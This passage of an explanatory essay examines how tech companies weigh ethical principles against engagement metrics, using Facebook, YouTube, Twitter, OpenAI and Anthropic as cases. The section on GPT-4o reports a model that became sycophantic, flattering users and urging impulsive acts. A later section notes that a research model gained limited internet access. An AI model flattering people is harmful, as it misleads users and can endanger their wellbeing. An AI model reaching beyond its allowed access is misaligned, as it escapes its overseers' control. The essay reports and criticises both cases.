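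Spector told Communications of the ACM that developers should test whether a model works well for subpopulations as well as on average. Here that means applying the 20% limit to each group. B fails that test, and C might too, since its overall rate of 12% could come from 30% of minors and 10% of adults. In that case the company would need a different feed for minors.

YouTube has used something close to this kind of constraint. It recommends videos to increase viewing and satisfaction, but in 2021 it also aimed to keep recommended views of "borderline" content below 0.5% of all views. Borderline videos, such as those claiming that the moon landing was fake, come close to breaking YouTube's rules. The constraint may reduce viewing less than one would expect. When the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. But the 0.5% limit on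 borderline views is also an average. It allows almost five million such views in every billion, and they could all go to a small group of people.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The main objection to the method is that H is itself a proxy. Among 1,000 users of setting B, 45 minors and 135 adults have regrets. If those 45 minors quit, regret among the remaining 955 users falls to 14%, although nobody has improved the feed.

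Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed provides a real metric on which to test the objection. Facebook used the new metric as a target, not a limit, but chose it at least partly for its users' good. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the company would favour posts from friends and family and posts that led to conversations. Zuckerberg cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. On 31 January, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had already reduced that time by roughly 5%.

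Facebook's engineers needed a numerical measure of "meaningful" to run the feed. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), describes the scoring from internal documents. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Multipliers depended on how the people knew each other. As described, the scoring did not distinguish friendly comments from furious ones.

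By the summer of 2018, Facebook's surveys showed that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts did best. One of his examples was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weighting of reshares amplified angry voices.

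Peretti had an interest in blaming the change, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%. The political parties may also have been glad to blame an algorithm. The change had benefits too, as users found posts shared by people close to them more meaningful. A Facebook spokesman said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Even so, the internal surveys and memos are strong evidence that the metric no longer measured what it was meant to measure.

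Facebook had reason to expect trouble, because its own surveys had shown the limits of these metrics two years earlier. Blank and Xu wrote in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016) that the company asked thousands of people a day to rate their feeds, and that likes, clicks, comments and shares did not always show what mattered to people. Later research on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why comments in particular can mislead. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the stated values of 715 American users with the values in the posts they saw. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with −0.15 for posts the algorithm promoted.

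The researchers think replies may be part of the cause, because people often reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies they recorded, but X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

The Facebook case supports Wiggins's warning that a KPI can advance a principle at first and later thwart it. It also suggests that his third step works, since staff noticed the problem within months. The fourth step was much slower. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of predicted reshares and comments further down the chain of sharing, but largely limited this to posts on civic and health topics. When a team proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was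 "a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. In the formula's terms, he was willing to reduce H as long as K did not fall, which reverses Wiggins's order of priority.

### Asking users what they want

If behaviour is such a poor guide, companies could ask people directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how much difference this would make on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

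The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and the political ones expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other side. Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So engagement was a passable proxy for what people wanted overall, but the average hid that it was a bad one for political tweets.

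The researchers also simulated a third feed by keeping the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see out of their roughly 20. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it removed tweets by the other political side. It also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Such a feed might well make people happier and still leave them with a more one-sided view of politics. The simulation drew on few tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, and nobody used the new feed.

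YouTube's surveys have the same limit. The company asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings of everyone who doesn't answer. But some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which the company doesn't want to recommend. Satisfaction surveys can measure users' preferences, but respect for law and public interest also requires a company to consider everyone else.

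### The GPT-4o update

Users' approval can mislead in another way when companies use it to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra signal in training GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

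The update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a possible danger to mental health.

The tests before launch had generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model at length before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against favourable numbers. It decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy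 in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Tukey's contrast fits the case well because the A/B test measured fairly precisely whether people liked the new model, while the testers had a vague answer to the better question of whether it behaved well. Wiggins's first step would not have been enough to prevent the mistake, because OpenAI already had a written principle against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company lacked a check of the new training signal against that principle, as in Wiggins's second step, and a rule for what to do when testers' judgments conflict with the metrics.

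OpenAI promised both kinds of change. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This commitment is a constraint in Wiggins's sense, except that H can be a tester's judgement instead of a number. OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubts would have to be to stop a release.

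## What would make a company keep its principles

Premise 5 is that companies will put principles first only if leaders and outside forces make them. Wiggins's own essays seem inconsistent on this point. In 2017 he doubted that companies could turn the Belmont principles into working rules, but in 2018 he gave them a four-step procedure that they would have to adopt by choice.

Wiggins's account of power partly reconciles the 2017 essay with the 2018 procedure. According to Spencer, he explained at Berkeley why a company would come to think ethics a good idea by pointing to the forces acting on it. On this reading, the essay is about what could make a company willing, and the procedure is for a company that already is. This reconciles them only if the outside forces are strong enough.

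### From three players to five and back

Wiggins took the idea from William Janeway, a venture capitalist who describes innovation as a game among three players. In the 2017 essay, the players are government, which regulates; the market, which pays for goods and services; and financial capitalism, the investors who bet on future profits. Those bets let a company grow quickly with no income, as Google and Facebook did before they sold advertising, or lose money on every sale, as some cheap ride-hailing services did.

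Wiggins added two players for companies that run on data. Users supply their attention and data, and data scientists build the algorithms that turn the data into revenue. Both groups are scarce, which gives them some power over the company. He counts users separately from consumers because advertisers provide the revenue on many platforms. Someone who uses Facebook for free can't withhold payment but can stop supplying data.

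By 2019 he was back to three players, though not the original three.

| Version | Players |
|---|---|
| Janeway, as Wiggins described him in 2017 | Government, the market, financial capitalism |
| Wiggins, 2017 | Investors, government, consumers, users, data scientists |
| Wiggins, since 2019 | State power, corporate power, people power |

People power combines the influence of users, customers and employees. Legal scholars call it "private ordering", but Wiggins told Hendrix that he prefers a name that matches those of the other two powers. Investors no longer appear as a separate player, which is a loss because an investor with enough money can keep a company running through a boycott.

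Wiggins calls the game unstable because it may never settle. He said in Future Hindsight's *People Power and AI* (2023) that this gives him hope, since people who believe that companies hold all the power think nothing can be done. But instability also means that a check on companies can disappear. In the same interview, he worried that the major technology companies were disbanding their AI ethics teams.

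### The levers

The state can regulate companies and people can sue them, and the fear of either may be enough to make a company change course. Wiggins's first example was Facebook's decision to keep its suicide alert tool out of the European Union, which he credited to European data protection. The example is awkward because the law may have protected people's data but denied some of them a tool that could have helped. At Berkeley he mentioned Netflix, which cancelled its second recommendation contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit. Researchers had shown that anyone who knew a little about a subscriber could find that person's record in Netflix's supposedly anonymous data. He also cited the engineer who went to prison for his part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

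People can boycott a company by refusing it their money, their data or their labour. Thomas and Wiggins gave most attention to labour. Google engineers had protested against the military contract Project Maven and against a censored search engine for China. Microsoft engineers had objected to a military contract for HoloLens headsets, and Amazon engineers had objected to selling facial recognition to the police. Thomas and Wiggins thought most engineers still did not realise how much collective power they had.

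Companies also restrain each other. DuckDuckGo sells itself as the search engine that does not track people, and competitors may have to respond. Apple acted more directly when it revoked Google's and Facebook's developer certificates for breaking its privacy rules. Wiggins, who was working for a newspaper at the time, also counts the press as a corporate check.

All these levers change what it costs a company to break a principle. A simple condition, which is not Wiggins's, shows how. Suppose that keeping the principle costs the company g in profit, and that breaking it brings a penalty L with probability p. A company that cares only about money keeps the principle if

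pL > g

Suppose the company would gain g = $10 million by breaking a principle, and the penalty L would be $100 million (both figures are invented). If the chance of a penalty is 5%, the expected penalty is $5 million, which is less than the gain, so the company breaks the principle. If a proposed bill raises the chance to 15%, the expected penalty rises to $15 million and the company keeps the principle, even before the bill becomes law.

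There is good evidence that fear of regulation works this way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Staff often used the risk of regulation to win support for ethics work, and laws not yet in force also helped. Privacy came first in all four studies that compared how practitioners ranked different concerns, probably because privacy law is comparatively strong. In two studies, work on explaining AI decisions also gained support once customers visibly asked for it.

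### Capability without intent

A company can keep its principles and still sell something that other people use to violate them. At Berkeley, Wiggins argued that whoever builds a new algorithm has some intent, but that the technology gives others only the capability. The algorithm then changes who can do what to whom. He credits this idea to Phillip Rogaway's paper *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, whose abstract begins with "Cryptography rearranges power." Ben Recht, a computer scientist, had sent him the paper and told him to read "data science" in place of "cryptography".

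If a company builds face recognition to help people find friends in their photographs, a police force that buys the software can still use it to identify protesters. To hold the buyer to its principles, the company would need a contract, a law, or some continuing control over the product.

### Ethics from the top

Thomas and Wiggins want ethics inside a company to start with its leaders, because leaders set the goals that eventually become KPIs. They consider the rank of the person who speaks about ethics a sign of how much the company values it. They write that this person should be the chief executive but at most companies is not. Employees need not wait for their leaders, though. Wiggins recalled a group of data scientists who wished their company had another company's ethics policy, and he thought they could get one by acting together.

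Wiggins gives an example from his own workplace, The New York Times, where a data governance committee dealt with responsible handling of data. The newspaper standardised how it deletes data and protects information that identifies people. For instance, a team that stores total page views does not need to keep readers' identities. Preparing for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had focused the committee's discussions, and Wiggins's team expected more such laws.

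So even here an outside force was partly responsible. It was also a fairly easy case, since a newspaper loses little by deleting identities it doesn't need. Stopping the newspaper from raising a metric that brought in subscribers would have been a harder test of the committee, and Thomas and Wiggins give no example of that.

### Who defines ethics

A company that writes its own principles can write them to suit itself. The lawyer who wanted to strangle ethics, whom Wiggins and Jones quote in their book, made this complaint. Wiggins told Hendrix that the lawyer's motive was reasonable, because powerful people often define ethics in ways that don't advance what others mean by the word, such as consumer protection.

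Using the Belmont principles partly answers the objection, because a public commission wrote them and no company can revise the text. But the company still interprets them and chooses who judges its conduct.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that agreement on principles achieves much. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on principles close to those of medical ethics. He argues that medicine has four things that make such principles work and that AI development lacks:

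1. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to act in the patient's interest. Companies and their employees owe their main duty to shareholders.
2. Medicine has a long professional history in which its norms changed after failures. The American Medical Association's code dealt only with professional conduct in 1847 and now covers a great many practices in detail. Software engineers have short, theoretical codes.
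3. Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing. Doctors rarely reason directly from high-level principles, because hospital policies already take account of them.
4. Legal and professional bodies can hold doctors accountable.

Mittelstadt also thinks that vague words such as "fairness" hide real disagreements, which appear only when someone has to build something. He warns that companies' ethical declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate. This is a serious problem for Wiggins, because his internal remedy could weaken his external one. A company that publishes principles may lower p in the condition above, the chance that it will ever be penalized for breaking them.

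The first two gaps matter less for the Belmont principles than for medical ethics in general. The commissioners wrote for research, where the investigator's aims often differ from the subject's. Doctors ran the Tuskegee study, and neither their duty to patients nor their profession's long history protected the men. Afterwards the government made review a condition of its funding. This suggests that accountability matters most, and it is also the gap legislators can most easily fill. Mittelstadt concedes that the approach would count as a success if it led to regulation giving companies clear duties to users.

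### What ethics staff report

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, asked what happens when companies employ people to put their principles into practice. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore leave out some of the worst or best experiences.

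Most product teams were friendly, but the ethics staff lacked the authority to change products. Managers resisted anything that might delay a launch. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships the staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Some staff avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product instead.

The same intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down, which amounts to proving that pL is greater than g. He never saw evidence strong enough to prove it. Lost engagement shows up in the company's figures almost at once, while the chance and cost of a future scandal are guesses. So if the ethics team has to prove its case first, outside pressure can be strong enough to justify a change and still fail to persuade the company.

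Ethics staff also took personal risks. One left his company because he expected to have to become a whistleblower without protection. Staff from marginalised groups often felt these pressures more strongly. Wiggins's advice that employees use their collective power is sound, but a small ethics team has little of it when raising a concern alone.

The interviews give some support to his emphasis on leaders. One man was told that a chief executive who made ethics one of the company's main metrics would change everything. But choosing the metric is difficult. When ethics staff recommended fairness tests, engineers asked whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and often nobody had a clear answer.

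Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 ethics professionals from eight companies in 2023 and found more formal procedures. Some companies required an ethics review before release, alongside privacy and security reviews. But at one company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, a scientist brought in before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Another team had added a fairness metric to its company's A/B testing system, but product teams could see the results and ignore them.

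Staff succeeded most often when they could present a problem as one of regulation or product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". A harm that breaks no law and affects only a small group of users fits neither description, although the principle of justice exists partly for such cases.

Similarly, in more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Studies since 2023 describe some progress, including more specialised jobs and more routine testing, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards employees' KPIs. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, but their main finding is unfavourable to the industry. The larger weakness is that most of the studies rely on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of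 what staff experience than of whether products improved.

### Review boards for companies

One remedy is to give companies something like an IRB. After the emotional contagion experiment, two Facebook researchers published *Evolving the IRB*, a paper that Thomas and Wiggins take as a sign that Facebook had set up a form of IRB. But such a board's authority comes from the company, which can overrule or abolish it.

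The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act, or DETOUR Act, would have required each large online operator in the United States to create "an internal Independent Review Board", according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2023). Warner introduced the bill with Deb Fischer, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune (U.S. Senate, *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act*). It was his third attempt, and the bill covered platforms with more than 100 million monthly users, as The Deep Dive's *Bipartisan Group of US Senators Reintroduce Bill to Protect Consumers* reported. These platforms would have needed users' informed consent for behavioural or psychological experiments. Warner's office said the bill would also prohibit designs meant to create compulsive use among people under 17.

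The bill never became law. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, dates it to 27 July 2023 and lists it as defunct. The bill would have gone further than an IRB, because its design rules would have applied whether or not a company was running an experiment. It is less clear how independent an internal board could be. The size threshold would also have exempted startups, which Deng and colleagues found struggle even more than large companies to support ethics work.

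### Wiggins on AI since 2024

Wiggins has continued to worry about corporate power. In a lecture, apparently in 2024, covered by Northeastern University's *What's the history of artificial intelligence?*, he said that power now lies with private companies that have abundant data and technology, and that "unchecked power is a concern".

Around October 2024 he told a podcast by the software company Alation that AI products contain countless subjective choices. In training a chatbot, for example, people follow a list of rules to decide which of two answers is better. Their judgments become part of the product, so he called it an illusion to present the result as unbiased. This complicates his claim about capability and intent, because a chatbot's buyer inherits many of the maker's choices, including any principles in the list of rules, even without inheriting the maker's purposes.

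On the same podcast, he said that managers and investors may stop hiring software engineers because they are unsure what AI will do, even if it does not replace anyone. He did not connect this to boycotts, but it weakens one of the sources of pressure on companies that he had identified. His 2017 argument relied on data scientists being scarce, and a refusal to work for a company matters less when the company is reluctant to hire.

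In his 2026 interview with Columbia College, Wiggins said that people have to struggle with ideas to learn, and that AI can remove the struggle. He thought this worsened a 20-year-old problem, an information economy designed to interrupt people's attention. He also said that a community can make and defend hard decisions more easily if it has first agreed on its mission, which is close to his advice to companies.

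In his new job at CNN, Wiggins now has to choose metrics of the kind he warned other companies about, which will test his advice. Columbia University's *Wiggins Takes on New Leadership and Research Roles in AI* (2026) reports that his team will use AI to increase advertising and subscription revenue, personalise what users see and support editorial decisions.

### OpenAI's release reviews

Two events in 2026 show how the internal and external forces work at AI companies. Wiggins has not applied his account to these events himself, so the connection is an inference.

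OpenAI's new system of reviews is the internal example. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

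In 2017, Wiggins doubted that companies would adopt this kind of rule. Like an IRB, it applies before the risky step. It could also give reviewers a point at which work stops until they approve it, which the ethics staff in the interviews lacked. OpenAI's pause shows that its leaders will accept some delay for safety. However, the company still writes the rules and can change them. Safety cases also deal mainly with harm, so a model could pass while questions of consent and fairness remain open. The system will face a harder test when reviewers object to a profitable model shortly before its launch.

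### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October.

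Anthropic was trying to solve the problem Wiggins had described at Berkeley. It wanted its limits on use to keep applying once a customer had the capability, and asked its customer to promise that they would. The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If that reasoning stands, a company that keeps enough control over a model to enforce its principles may lose government customers because of that control.

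The dispute also counts against a simple reading of premise 5. Wiggins mostly presents state power as a restraint on companies that would otherwise behave badly, but here the state penalised a company for insisting on a limit. The government raised g, the cost of keeping the principle in the condition above, and Anthropic's leaders have so far kept to it, going to court instead of giving way.

The state was also divided. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's ruling against the company on the other designation still stood in mid-November.
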